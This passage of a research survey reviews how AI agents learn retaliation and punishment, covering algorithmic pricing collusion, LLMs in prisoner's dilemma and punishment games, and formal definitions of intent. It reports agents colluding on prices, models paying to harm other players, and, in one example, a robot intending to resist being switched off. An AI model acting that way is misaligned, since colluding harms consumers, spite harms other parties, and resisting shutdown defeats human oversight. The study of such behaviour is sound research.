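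In Tang and colleagues' method, each agent first trains a network to predict which of another player's actions would most reduce the agent's own reward. If the other player takes an action that the network predicts is more harmful than average, the agent may fine that player, with larger fines for more harmful actions. The chance of a fine falls if earlier fines have not reduced the other player's defections.

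The simplest test was a game in which each of five players decides whether to put 1 point into a pot. The pot triples and all five share it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point and loses 0.4. If the four other players each fine a non-contributor more than 0.1 points, contributing becomes the better choice. The agents needed larger fines to learn to contribute. All of them contributed when the fine was at least 0.3, even if the punisher lost 1.4 points for each full fine. With a fine of 0.2, they all contributed only if the punisher lost no more than 0.4.

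Knowing whom to punish made the biggest difference. In the coin game, the agents' combined reward was 24.6 when a trained network identified whom to punish and 0.01 when the researchers replaced it with an untrained one. Making the agents less likely to impose fines that did not work hardly mattered when they played each other, because they soon stopped defecting. Against a program that always defected, this change kept the agent from losing reward on punishment that had no effect.

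A fixed formula sets the fines, so these agents do not choose to punish in the way they choose their other moves. Reward teaches them to recognise harm and to avoid being fined. The experiment is good evidence that well-aimed punishment encourages cooperation, but poor evidence that agents would punish on their own when doing so lowers their own reward. The failures of the other methods suggest that they often would not.

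### A price war that looks like punishment

Economists have studied learned punishment most closely in pricing programs, because courts and regulators might treat it as a sign of a cartel. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two simulated firms set prices by Q-learning. They reported that the programs learned to charge high prices without communicating, and kept them high through "a finite phase of punishment followed by a gradual return to cooperation".

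Each firm could choose among 15 prices. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and the firms' combined profit would be highest at about 1.93. Each program kept a table with a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices the two firms might have charged in the previous period, and learned the long-run value of each possible response. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reports that average profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the highest combined level.

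Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and both typically returned to their earlier prices within five to seven periods. The program that cut first ended up worse off. This pattern is consistent with limited retaliation, and the researchers concluded that the threat of retaliation was keeping prices high.

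The other possibility is incomplete learning. The programs try random prices less often as training goes on and spend most of their time near the prices they have already settled on, so they may never find a profitable way to undercut the rival. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls high prices genuine collusion when punishment sustains them, and spurious collusion when the programs have failed to find the profitable price cut. It reports that Abada and Lambin attribute the apparent collusion to imperfect exploration.

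den Boer and colleagues showed that the same fall and recovery in prices can come from strategies that are not collusive at all. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises set off price wars too. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, described programs that learned to respond to their own price cuts with a period of low prices, without using any information about the rival. Such a program would appear to be taking part in a price war even though it could not retaliate.

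*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), however, found that programs did learn to punish changes in price. It used a market simple enough for its author to interpret what they had learned. The most successful programs used win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats an action that has gone well and changes one that has not. But den Boer and colleagues found that programs did not systematically learn collusive strategies in a simple market with only two prices.

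### Separating punishment from incomplete learning

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, then switched off learning and tested them. They replicated the original result. When they forced one program to cut its price, its rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier pattern.

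They then forced one program to raise its price. This sends customers to the rival, so a rival responding to harm would have no reason to lower its own price. In 960 pairs, it did so anyway. The pricing programs responded in much the same way to help and to harm, unlike the chimpanzees Jensen and colleagues tested, which responded more strongly to theft.

This does not settle whether the price war deters cheating because, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, two firms could sustain an agreement by punishing any departure from it, upwards or downwards. The more decisive test is whether cheating is profitable. With learning switched off, the rival's response to every pair of prices is known, so the researchers could calculate the most profitable way to exploit it.

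The threat of a price war made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs, which agrees with Calvano and colleagues. But the best strategy, which could vary prices over many periods, would have increased a firm's long-run profit by an average of 17.5%. In all but one pair, at least one firm could have gained by changing its strategy. The firms kept their prices high because they had not found these more profitable strategies.

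The return to high prices was also weak evidence of forgiveness. Once learning stops, the last pair of prices determines the next, so every starting point eventually leads to a fixed pair of prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the trained pairs of programs, all 225 starting points led to the same fixed pair or cycle, so those programs would have returned to their usual prices after any disturbance. Even programs whose tables held random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for the trained ones.

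Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched programs with partners from other training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximises joint profit, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. If each program had learned a general strategy of cooperating and punishing, more cooperation should have survived the change of partner. DORA had a similar problem in Diplomacy.

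One limit of this evidence is that the programs trained for a fixed number of steps, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained theirs until their choices stopped changing. In five pairs retrained under that original stopping rule, the best plan still gained an average of 10.4%, but five pairs is a small sample. The findings also come from programs that store their estimates in a table, and programs that use neural networks may learn something different.

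The dispute matters beyond economics because reward may not explain these programs' price wars, even though they had no human data to imitate. Late in training, they rarely tried prices far from their usual ones, so many of the relevant table entries rested on a few trials or had never changed from their starting values. A program can therefore retaliate even if retaliating never earned it anything in training. Establishing the reward explanation requires showing that retaliation improved the agent's score, as well as ruling out imitation and intent.

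### Adding human data

The effect of reward is harder to identify when an agent has also learned from people. The human data used to train Cicero and language models already contains plenty of retaliation, so later training on reward doesn't have to create the habit. That training might strengthen the habit or leave it unchanged. It might even remove it, since independent learners often end up defecting against everyone.

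Results from small games also do not transfer easily to large ones. Baker's agents learned reciprocity in a game with two actions, but one expert thought that DORA, which also learned without human data, did not allow for vindictive opponents in Diplomacy. The experiments differ in size, rewards and training methods, so it is unclear which difference matters.

A direct test would take several copies of the same network trained on human play and train each with a different reward. Before and after this training, the experimenter would measure how differently each copy treats a player who has attacked it and one who has not. If that difference grew only in copies for which retaliation increased the reward, reward would explain the growth, but the initial difference would still need another explanation.

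## Experiments on language models in repeated and punishment games

Few researchers can retrain a commercial language model, so most vary the game instead. They can include an invented history of play in the prompt, the text that describes the game to the model. This makes it easy to compare a model's response to a betrayal with its response to a friendly partner. The cause of a response is harder to identify, because most of these models have learned from both human writing and reward.

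### GPT-4 after a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five language models play the prisoner's dilemma against each other and against three simple programs. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. A lone defector got 10 and the other player got 0. The researchers told the models that the game would last ten rounds. One of the programs defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

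Against this program, OpenAI's GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every later round, finishing with 90 points to the program's 10. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, defected only once against the same program. GPT-4 also cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated, so its defections were a response to the first program's defection and count as retaliation.

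GPT-4's play against both opponents fits grim trigger, the game-theory strategy of permanent retaliation, better than it fits maximizing points. By retaliating, GPT-4 scored more than the 72 points it would have got by cooperating again from the second round. But it cooperated with the steady cooperator and scored 80, when defecting would have scored 100. GPT-4 could have learned grim trigger from its training data.

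Two further tests changed what the researchers told GPT-4 about the other player. When they said the other player would defect once and cooperate otherwise, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earns the most. When they mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again. That remark doesn't change the payoffs, so defecting still earns more in every round. GPT-4's return to cooperation looks more like the human habit of excusing accidents than like a better calculation.

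Other early studies differ on how forgiving language models are. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), a version of GPT set up to be fair almost always cooperated in the first of five rounds, but after cooperating with a defector it cooperated again only about 2% of the time. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 tended to cooperate more than people do.

### Newer models

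Results from 2023 are a poor guide to current models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations.

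Small models are also a poor guide to how large ones behave. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, and its four largest models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time. A model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size, so Affonso attributes the differences mainly to training. The comparison doesn't show which part of training is responsible.

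Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected. A much lower rate after defections than after cooperation would be evidence of retaliation, but a low rate after defections could by itself just mean that the model defects against everyone. GPT-5 Nano, for example, cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, including the first, so it had almost no cooperation to withdraw from a player who defected.

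Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time in the ninth, but never in the tenth and last. This need not be retaliation, since defecting in a known last round raises a player's score anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up that gain in 57% of last rounds by cooperating.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that language models cooperated less when the prompt included more of the game's history, though some, such as Llama-3.3-70B, kept cooperating and often used a cooperative move to repair trust after an early defection. A model may therefore appear forgiving or vindictive partly because of how many past rounds the experimenter shows it.

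### Apologies and compensation

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested how four recent models behave after a betrayal. They told two copies of the same model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and chose its next move. Scores were penalties, so lower was better, and a player who defected against a cooperator got 0 while the cooperator got 10.

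The table shows how often each side cooperated next when the offender had apologised. The last column gives the rate for the player who received the apology when both players had defected.

| Model | Offender | Victim | After both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 50% |

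The other player had defected and apologised in both situations, yet every model cooperated less often when it was the only player harmed, with the largest gap, 54 percentage points, for Gemini. A tit-for-tat player would have defected in both cases, so these models were not simply copying the last move. GPT-5.5 and Gemini came closer to the arrangement in which an offender cooperates while its victim defects against it for one round (see the game theory section). But the victims defected only about a third of the time with GPT-5.5 and about half of the time with Gemini.

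Players betrayed by Claude returned to cooperation 76% of the time after an apology and 46% of the time without one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for nearly every betrayal, so the same comparison can't be made for them. When the models saw only the latest round, both Mistral players apologised in all 30 trials that followed a one-sided betrayal, but both then defected in all 30.

In a second experiment, an offender could also compensate the victim by taking on some of the victim's penalty points. Transferring 5 points would leave both players with 5. The table covers 30 betrayals per model.

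| Model | Offenders that paid | Average payment | Victims that cooperated after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 3% |

For Gemini, payment seems to have replaced retaliation, since victims often defected when they received only an apology. With Claude, by contrast, both players cooperated after 9 of 16 unpaid apologies but only 3 of 14 paid ones. Ufeoshi and colleagues point out that the models chose when to pay, so whatever led an offender to pay could also have affected what happened next. The models that paid more on average also got more cooperation, but with only four models, which differ in many other ways, this can't show that the amount mattered.

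In the round after a betrayal, the offender cooperated and the victim defected in 17 of Mistral's 30 compensated cases. Under the game's rules, that outcome reduces the victim's penalty to 0, so the victim could have defected out of either self-interest or a grudge. Confusion may also explain some defections. In one trial, Claude proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection, and both then chose it. Judging by the moves alone, a reader would have thought both players were refusing to forgive. Ufeoshi and colleagues chose that exchange as an illustration, and it does not show how common such mistakes were.

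### Retaliation in a quantity game

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can only cooperate or defect, so self-protection and punishment often call for the same move. A game with a range of possible moves can separate them. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used a game in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The players were copies of Google's Gemini Pro. If the agent produces *x* and its rival produces *y*, the agent's profit is

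15*x* − *x*(*x* + *y*).

In an experiment by Yao and colleagues, two agents playing as firms had each settled by the fifth round on producing 3.75, the quantity that maximizes their total profit. In the sixth round, the experimenters made one agent produce 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75. The other agent responded by producing 5.0, which Yao and colleagues describe as tit-for-tat retaliation.

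Profit alone can explain most of that increase. If its rival produces *y*, the agent earns the most by producing (15 − *y*)/2, which is 4.6875 when *y* is 5.625. The table compares that choice with keeping output unchanged and with what the agent did.

| Agent's quantity | Agent's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 (no change) | 21.09 | 31.64 |
| 4.6875 (most profitable) | 21.97 | 26.37 |
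| 5.0 (chosen) | 21.88 | 24.61 |

The first three quarters of the rise, from 3.75 to 4.6875, increased the agent's profit. The last quarter reduced its profit by about 0.10 and the rival's by about 1.76, which meets the definition of costly punishment. A planner that maximized its own profit minus α times the rival's would make the same choice if α were 1/9.

Even so, the choice of 5.0 has simpler explanations. It is the equilibrium quantity when the game is played once, and both agents had chosen it in the first round. Returning to the one-round equilibrium after a rival cheats is a textbook strategy. If the agent also expected the rival to return to 5.0, then 5.0 was its best choice and it expected to lose nothing. Yao and colleagues offer another explanation, a preference for producing similar amounts, which they fit to the same number. We can't tell from a single choice which explanation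 is right.

The timing is also unclear. The firms choose at the same time, so the agent should not have known about the rival's 5.625 when it picked its quantity for the sixth round, yet the analysis treats the agent's 5.0 as a reply within that round. In the seventh round, the rival cut its output to 2.5 and the agent went back to 3.75. Yao and colleagues interpret this as full concern for joint profit with no punishment left, but their equation gives that result if the rival produces 3.75, not 2.5.

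Some of the behaviour may have come from the prompt. In a related game about sharing a resource, Yao and colleagues told the agents to bid high in the round after an opponent exploited them, as punishment, so an agent that did this was following instructions. The prompt they print for the quantity game contains no such advice, but agents given prompts of that kind tended to change their quantities slowly, so the cooperative run may have used a more detailed prompt.

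By the end of the quantity game, the agent had stopped cooperating and chose whatever earned it most. Yao and colleagues write that agents stopped punishing in the last round because punishment could no longer bring any benefit. An agent that wanted its rival to suffer would have had no reason to stop.

### Paying to punish

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave models a direct choice between paying to punish and doing nothing. They also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

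The prompt for one game described the model giving its partner 50 points, which the game doubled, and the partner giving nothing back. This left the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model could then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. In another game, one participant gained 30 points by making another lose 50, and the model, as an observer, could punish the taker on the same terms. Each model played each game 100 times.

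| Model | Punished its own partner | Punished a taker who had harmed someone else |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79% | 100% |

GPT-4o nearly always gave up points to punish an offence against a stranger but rarely punished one against itself, the opposite of what a personal grudge would produce. But the offence against the stranger was worse, because it made the stranger lose points, while the partner who wronged GPT-4o had only failed to return a favour. GPT-4o may have been responding to the type of offence, regardless of the victim.

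In every model family that Li and Shirado tested, reasoning models punished their own partners less than non-reasoning models did. This would be expected if models pick up people's habits of punishment from training text and reasoning leads them to account for the payoff they lose by punishing. The other punishment results fit this explanation less well. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, punished takers slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 did. Its minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game also averaged 21.9 points out of 100, compared with 10.0 for DeepSeek-V3, so it was willing to give up more to reject a low offer.

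The models in each pair also differ in more than how long they reason. Li and Shirado varied the reasoning of a single model, GPT-4o, when testing contributions to a common fund. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when it had to write out fifteen steps first. They did not run the same test for punishment, so differences in training could account for the punishment results.

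This experiment doesn't rule out deterrence, because the prompts describe future interaction as "uncertain". It also doesn't separate punishment for an offence from dislike of being behind. Giving up 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's narrows the partner's lead from 150 points to 126, which would appeal to a player that only disliked being behind. In a control like the one in the chimpanzee experiment, the partner would get 200 points by luck, and researchers would check whether the model still gave up points to reduce the partner's total.

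Li and Shirado's models date from 2024 and early 2025. Ufeoshi and colleagues tested much newer models, but the players in their study could only refuse to cooperate and could not pay to punish others. Cooperation has changed so much between model generations that the rates in the table may be a poor guide to models released since.

### Punishing the players who gave most

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested the open Qwen 2.5 models at six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot, and each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. In one version, agents could then punish each other by paying 1 token to remove 3 from a chosen group member.

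When people play this game, the option to punish raises contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens. The Qwen agents contributed slightly less with punishment than without it. In the table, a positive targeting figure means agents who contributed more received more punishment. The last column gives the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

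| Parameters (billions) | Change in final contribution | Targeting in round 1 | Targeting in all rounds | Received and then gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | −2.20 | 1.41 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −2.32 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | −1.97 | −0.54 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | −2.18 | 1.04 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 | −0.51 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

Researchers call it antisocial punishment when players punish those who contribute most. Among people, it can be revenge, as when low contributors who have been fined punish the high contributors they suspect of fining them. Teo concludes that the Qwen agents were not retaliating, because the correlations in the last column are all close to zero.

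The prompts undermine that conclusion. Teo states that the appendix reproduces every prompt exactly, and none of those prompts tells an agent that anyone has punished it. When an agent decides whom to punish, it sees only what each member contributed in the current round. It can't retaliate for a punishment it doesn't know about, so the correlations would be near zero however vindictive the model was.

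The same omission could explain why punishment did not raise contributions. The prompts that ask for a contribution never mention punishment, so the agents had no threat to respond to. Those prompts do list past earnings. If fines had been deducted from those earnings, an agent might have noticed that it had received less than it should have, which could explain the small drop. The printed example includes no fines, so it doesn't show whether they were deducted.

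The missing information does not affect the first-round results, because nobody had yet punished anyone. The models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters already punished larger contributors more in that round. Those players had done no harm, so this was not retaliation. It does meet the payoff definition of spite, because the agent paid to reduce another player's tokens, and the target, which never learned of the fine, could not change its behaviour in response.

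A wish to hurt generous players is still an unlikely explanation. The prompt lists each member beside a number, such as 14, 8 and 11, and asks how many punishment points to give each. A small model may tend to write a larger number next to a larger one. It may also mistake the points for a reward, especially when the prompt says "assign points" and leaves out the word punishment. Teo reports that the targeting changed direction between model sizes and shifted substantially with the wording. Misunderstanding explains this more easily than a steady dislike of high contributors does. The largest model, which was probably the best at following the rules, punished low contributors more.

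### Telling a copied strategy from a calculation

A model that defects after the other player defects may have worked out that doing so raises its score, or it may have recognised a famous game and repeated the usual advice. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing something that would affect the model's behaviour under only one of them. The table lists some possible changes.

| Change | A model that calculates its own payoff | A model that repeats a familiar strategy |
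|---|---|---|
| Swap the payoffs of "cooperate" and "defect" | Switches to the other word | Keeps choosing the same word |
| Multiply every payoff by ten | No change | May change, as people sometimes do |
| Translate the rules | No change | May change |
| Announce the last round | Stops paying to punish | May go on punishing |
| Hide who did the punishing | Punishes less if it was building a reputation | May not change |

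Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and a smaller model, Mistral-Nemo, on two versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, mutual cooperation brings each prisoner one year in jail and mutual defection brings three. The other version swaps the words "cooperate" and "defect", so that "cooperate" is the selfish choice. Each model made its opening move 20 times in each version, both with and without reasoning first.

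When the prompt named the game as an iterated prisoner's dilemma, both models chose "cooperate" every time, even when the payoffs were swapped, which shows that they were following the word. They would have looked generous if tested only with the normal payoffs, and selfish if tested only with the swapped ones.

Ong then removed the name. In a third version, Ong also replaced the words with X and Y, and the prison terms with losses in dollars. The table shows how often the models chose "defect", or Y, in the swapped game, where it was the cooperative move.

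| Model | Game named | Name removed | Letters and dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0% | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | 0% | 15% | 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo, answering directly | 0% | 0% | 90% |

With neutral wording, both models mostly followed the payoffs. When the familiar words remained, reasoning did not prevent habitual choices. When only the game's name was removed, GPT-4o did worse with reasoning than without it, apparently because it still recognised the game and recalled some of the swapped payoffs incorrectly.

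Ong looked only at opening moves, so the experiment shows that a model can copy the first step of tit-for-tat but doesn't show whether it copies the retaliation. Testing that would require swapping the payoffs after a betrayal. Akata and colleagues tested retaliation under different labels, replacing the names of the moves with letters and stating the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. GPT-4 still played unforgivingly in nearly all versions, so the word "defect" was not the trigger, though GPT-4 could still have recognised the game from its payoffs.

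Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied every payoff by 0.1, 1 or 10 and ran the same ten-round games in English and Vietnamese. Neither change affects which move is best, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played differently depending on the stakes and the language, and the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, describe an earlier comparison of five languages in which English prompts produced more cooperation than Arabic or Mandarin ones. A player that only calculated its payoff would have no reason to vary its play like this, but one whose habits came from text might well do so, since the text in each language differs.

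Huynh and colleagues also trained a program to match each model's moves to standard strategies, including tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and always defecting. They call the matched strategy a "behavioural intention", meaning a rule that turns past moves into the next one, and say explicitly that the models have no genuine intentions. A match is weak evidence of copying too, because a model could arrive at tit-for-tat by calculation, and because different strategies often produce the same moves. For example, tit-for-tat, permanent retaliation and unconditional cooperation look the same against a partner who never defects.

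Some models retaliate because their prompts tell them to. Leon and colleagues had small open models play 15-round games in Portuguese as 20 different characters. One of these, Hugo, had a harsh upbringing and "retaliates if betrayed". A model that defects as Hugo after a betrayal is following its character description, and the same model might forgive if it were given a trusting character.

Models have responded differently to an announced last round. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, or when they varied the chance that the game would continue. Teo's largest Qwen model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but announcing the final round made almost no difference. Its contributions seem to have depended on the general type of game rather than on any reasoning about what the last round implied. In Affonso's tests, Gemini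 3 Pro defected every time.

Gemini's response looks like calculation, but defecting in the last round is also standard textbook advice, which a model could have learned as a rule. An experimenter could test this by changing only the final round's payoffs so that cooperating earned more. A model that still defected against every partner would be repeating the rule. If it cooperated with a partner who had always been friendly but defected against one who had betrayed it, it would be giving up points to retaliate, with no later round to recover them.

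## What stated reasons and internal measurements show about intent

A model that gives up points in the final round to defect against a player who betrayed it can't be seeking a later gain, but it may still be following a habit. Researchers can look for its motive in the reasons it writes and in its network's internal activity, but they first need a definition of intent that applies to programs.

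### What it takes to intend harm

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted otherwise had its action not affected that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop this into a definition for machine learning systems. An outcome was the agent's reason for its action if another action would have been at least as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome.

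In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he could get the money without it. He does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that the fire will destroy it, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

With a single alternative and a single outcome, the definition comes down to

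U(alternative) < U(attack) ≤ U(alternative, with the outcome guaranteed),

where U is the agent's utility. The Sanctioning agent in DeepMind's Diplomacy experiments meets this condition. In the example given earlier, attacking the player who broke a contract was worth 0.02 to the agent, and carrying on as before was worth −0.10. If the deviator's chance of winning were going to fall from 0.30 to 0.15 anyway, carrying on would be worth 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, and the agent would not attack. It therefore intends the deviator's loss.

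Cicero does not meet the condition when all its moves have the same expected score. If its utility is its score, the alternative is as good as the attack, so the first inequality fails. If its utility also includes its preference for human-like moves, the attack is better only because people make it more often. Guaranteeing the traitor's loss would not make any other move more human-like, so the second inequality fails.

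Intent in this sense is broader than malice. A player who weakens a rival to win also intends the rival's loss, because the player would not need to attack if the rival were going to weaken anyway. Ward and colleagues designed the definition to include such means, so a robot that fetches coffee intends every necessary step, including resisting anyone who tries to switch it off. To test whether an agent values harm for its own sake, an experimenter must also hold the agent's score constant and see whether the rival's loss still affects the agent's choice.

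An agent may also have more than one sufficient reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch and would be satisfied by either death. He would plant it even if it could hurt only one of them, so the simple idea wrongly implies that he intends neither death. They solve this by considering both deaths together.

The same problem can arise in a game. Suppose an attack loses an agent 1 point of utility, but captures a centre worth 2 to the agent and causes the traitor a loss that the agent also values at 2. The attack has a net value of 3. If it only harms the traitor or only captures the centre, its net value is still 1, so the agent attacks in both cases. The agent stops only when the attack would do neither. An experimenter who removed only the harm would wrongly conclude that the agent did not value it.

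The result also depends on which alternative the experimenter compares the action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but he intends only to impress her if the alternative is another job with the same pay. Similarly, in Diplomacy, comparing an attack on a traitor with an equally profitable attack on a bystander removes profit from the comparison.

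### Inferring intent from behaviour

An agent's utilities and beliefs are usually hidden, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test of intent. The experimenter guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. The researchers apply the test to agents trained on the video game CoinRun. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of it, it still went to the end of the level. Although it had been rewarded for getting coins in training, it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with the coin in varied positions did change its route.

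Retaliation could work the same way. An agent might earn reward because its reprisals weaken dangerous neighbours, but learn only to attack whoever attacked it last. It would then keep attacking a neighbour that was already certain to lose.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions of their definition of intent agree for an agent that makes the best choice under every possible change and departs from its usual behaviour only for a strict gain. They argue that OpenAI's GPT-4 is close enough to such an agent for the behavioural version to be useful. Ong's experiment is a reason to doubt this, because the later GPT-4o chose the word "cooperate" even after Ong swapped the payoffs.

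One of the paper's own examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user and stopped once this was unnecessary. More plausibly, the extra sentence drew attention to what the instructions were for, or led GPT-4 to give avoiding harm more weight relative to being helpful. Telling a game-playing model that its betrayer will lose anyway could have similar side effects, so the experiment needs a control in which the added sentence doesn't change the outcome.

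### Prediction and role-play

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more permissive standard, under which attributing beliefs and aims to a system is justified if doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. Someone playing against a Sanctioning agent could predict its moves fairly well by assuming that it wants the deviator to lose, without knowing anything about its networks. People predict one another in much the same way, since they have no direct access to one another's intentions either.

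However, different aims can predict the same moves. In a two-player zero-sum game, for example, a player who wants to win and one who wants the opponent to lose will play the same way. Telling such aims apart requires situations in which their predictions differ, so in practice Dennett's standard leads to much the same experiments as the behavioural test. A program that perfectly imitates vengeful people has their aims by Dennett's standard, but may not under the version of Ward and colleagues' definition that depends on the agent's own beliefs and utilities.

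In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and colleagues (2023) apply words such as "belief" and "goal" to the character a model plays. They compare the model to an improvising actor who has not settled on a part. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and fewer fit as it continues. After a betrayal in a war game, a vengeful general may fit as well as a patient diplomat. This view lets researchers describe a model's behaviour in ordinary psychological terms without assuming the model has a human-like mind. The view also fits the case of Hugo, the vengeful character in Leon and colleagues' experiment.

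If a model retaliates because it is playing a role, its retaliation should change when the role changes. Role-play would be a harder explanation to defend if the model aimed to harm across different characters, wordings and unfamiliar games, though training could also have given it one vindictive character that it plays by default. In that case, it makes little practical difference whether the model or its character intends the harm, because the other player suffers the same losses.

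### Five changes to one attack

Suppose an agent loses a centre to a neighbour and then attacks that neighbour. An experimenter restores the position and changes one fact at a time. In the table, "reward" describes an agent that maximises the score it now expects, and "intent" describes one that values the neighbour's loss for its own sake.

| Change | Reward | Imitation | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
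| The attack no longer hurts the neighbour | Stops if its gain depended on the harm | Continues if people usually would | Stops |
| The earlier harm was an accident | Continues if attacking still pays | Attacks less if people excuse accidents | Stops if it blames only deliberate harm |
| Nobody will know who attacked | Stops if it was protecting its reputation | Changes as much as people do | Continues |
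| The attack costs more | Stops once the cost exceeds the gain | Changes as much as people do | Continues up to some price |
| Another move hurts the neighbour more | Switches only if its own score rises | Keeps to the usual reprisal | Switches |

An agent that learned to retaliate from past rewards might not respond to any of these changes, especially if they never occurred in training. The accident test also does little to distinguish imitation from a grudge. GPT-4 began cooperating again when Akata and colleagues told it that players sometimes make mistakes. A model copying human habits would do this, and so would one that resents only deliberate harm.

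The last change in the table is more useful. Suppose the usual attack takes one centre from the neighbour, an order that people rarely play would take two, and the agent's own score is the same either way. An agent that values the neighbour's loss should find the rare order. A program trained to predict vengeful people might also find it, if it has learned that they look for the most damaging move. The experimenter can make this less likely by using a new game with no records of human play.

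None of these tests fully excludes self-defence, since a neighbour who has attacked once may attack again. In an experiment with people, opponents who had just competed could credibly bind themselves not to attack each other, so an attack on someone who had done so could not be pre-emptive. Aggression against these defenceless opponents and pre-emptive retaliation were both important. The option reduced conflict overall, but many people did not use it. When two people who had declined it met, the conflict was worse than when nobody had the option, presumably because each took the other's refusal as a warning.

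With a program, the experimenter can impose the restriction, for example by freezing the neighbour's units for the rest of the game, so there is no refusal to learn from. If the agent still attacks to its own disadvantage, it is not defending itself against that neighbour, though it may be following a habit or warning other players.

### Reasons written during a game

Language models can explain each move in words. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments that mixed language models with standard strategies such as tit-for-tat. The language models wrote almost 32,000 short rationales, one before each move. The table shows how often three older, small models cooperated again in the round after they had cooperated and their partner had defected.

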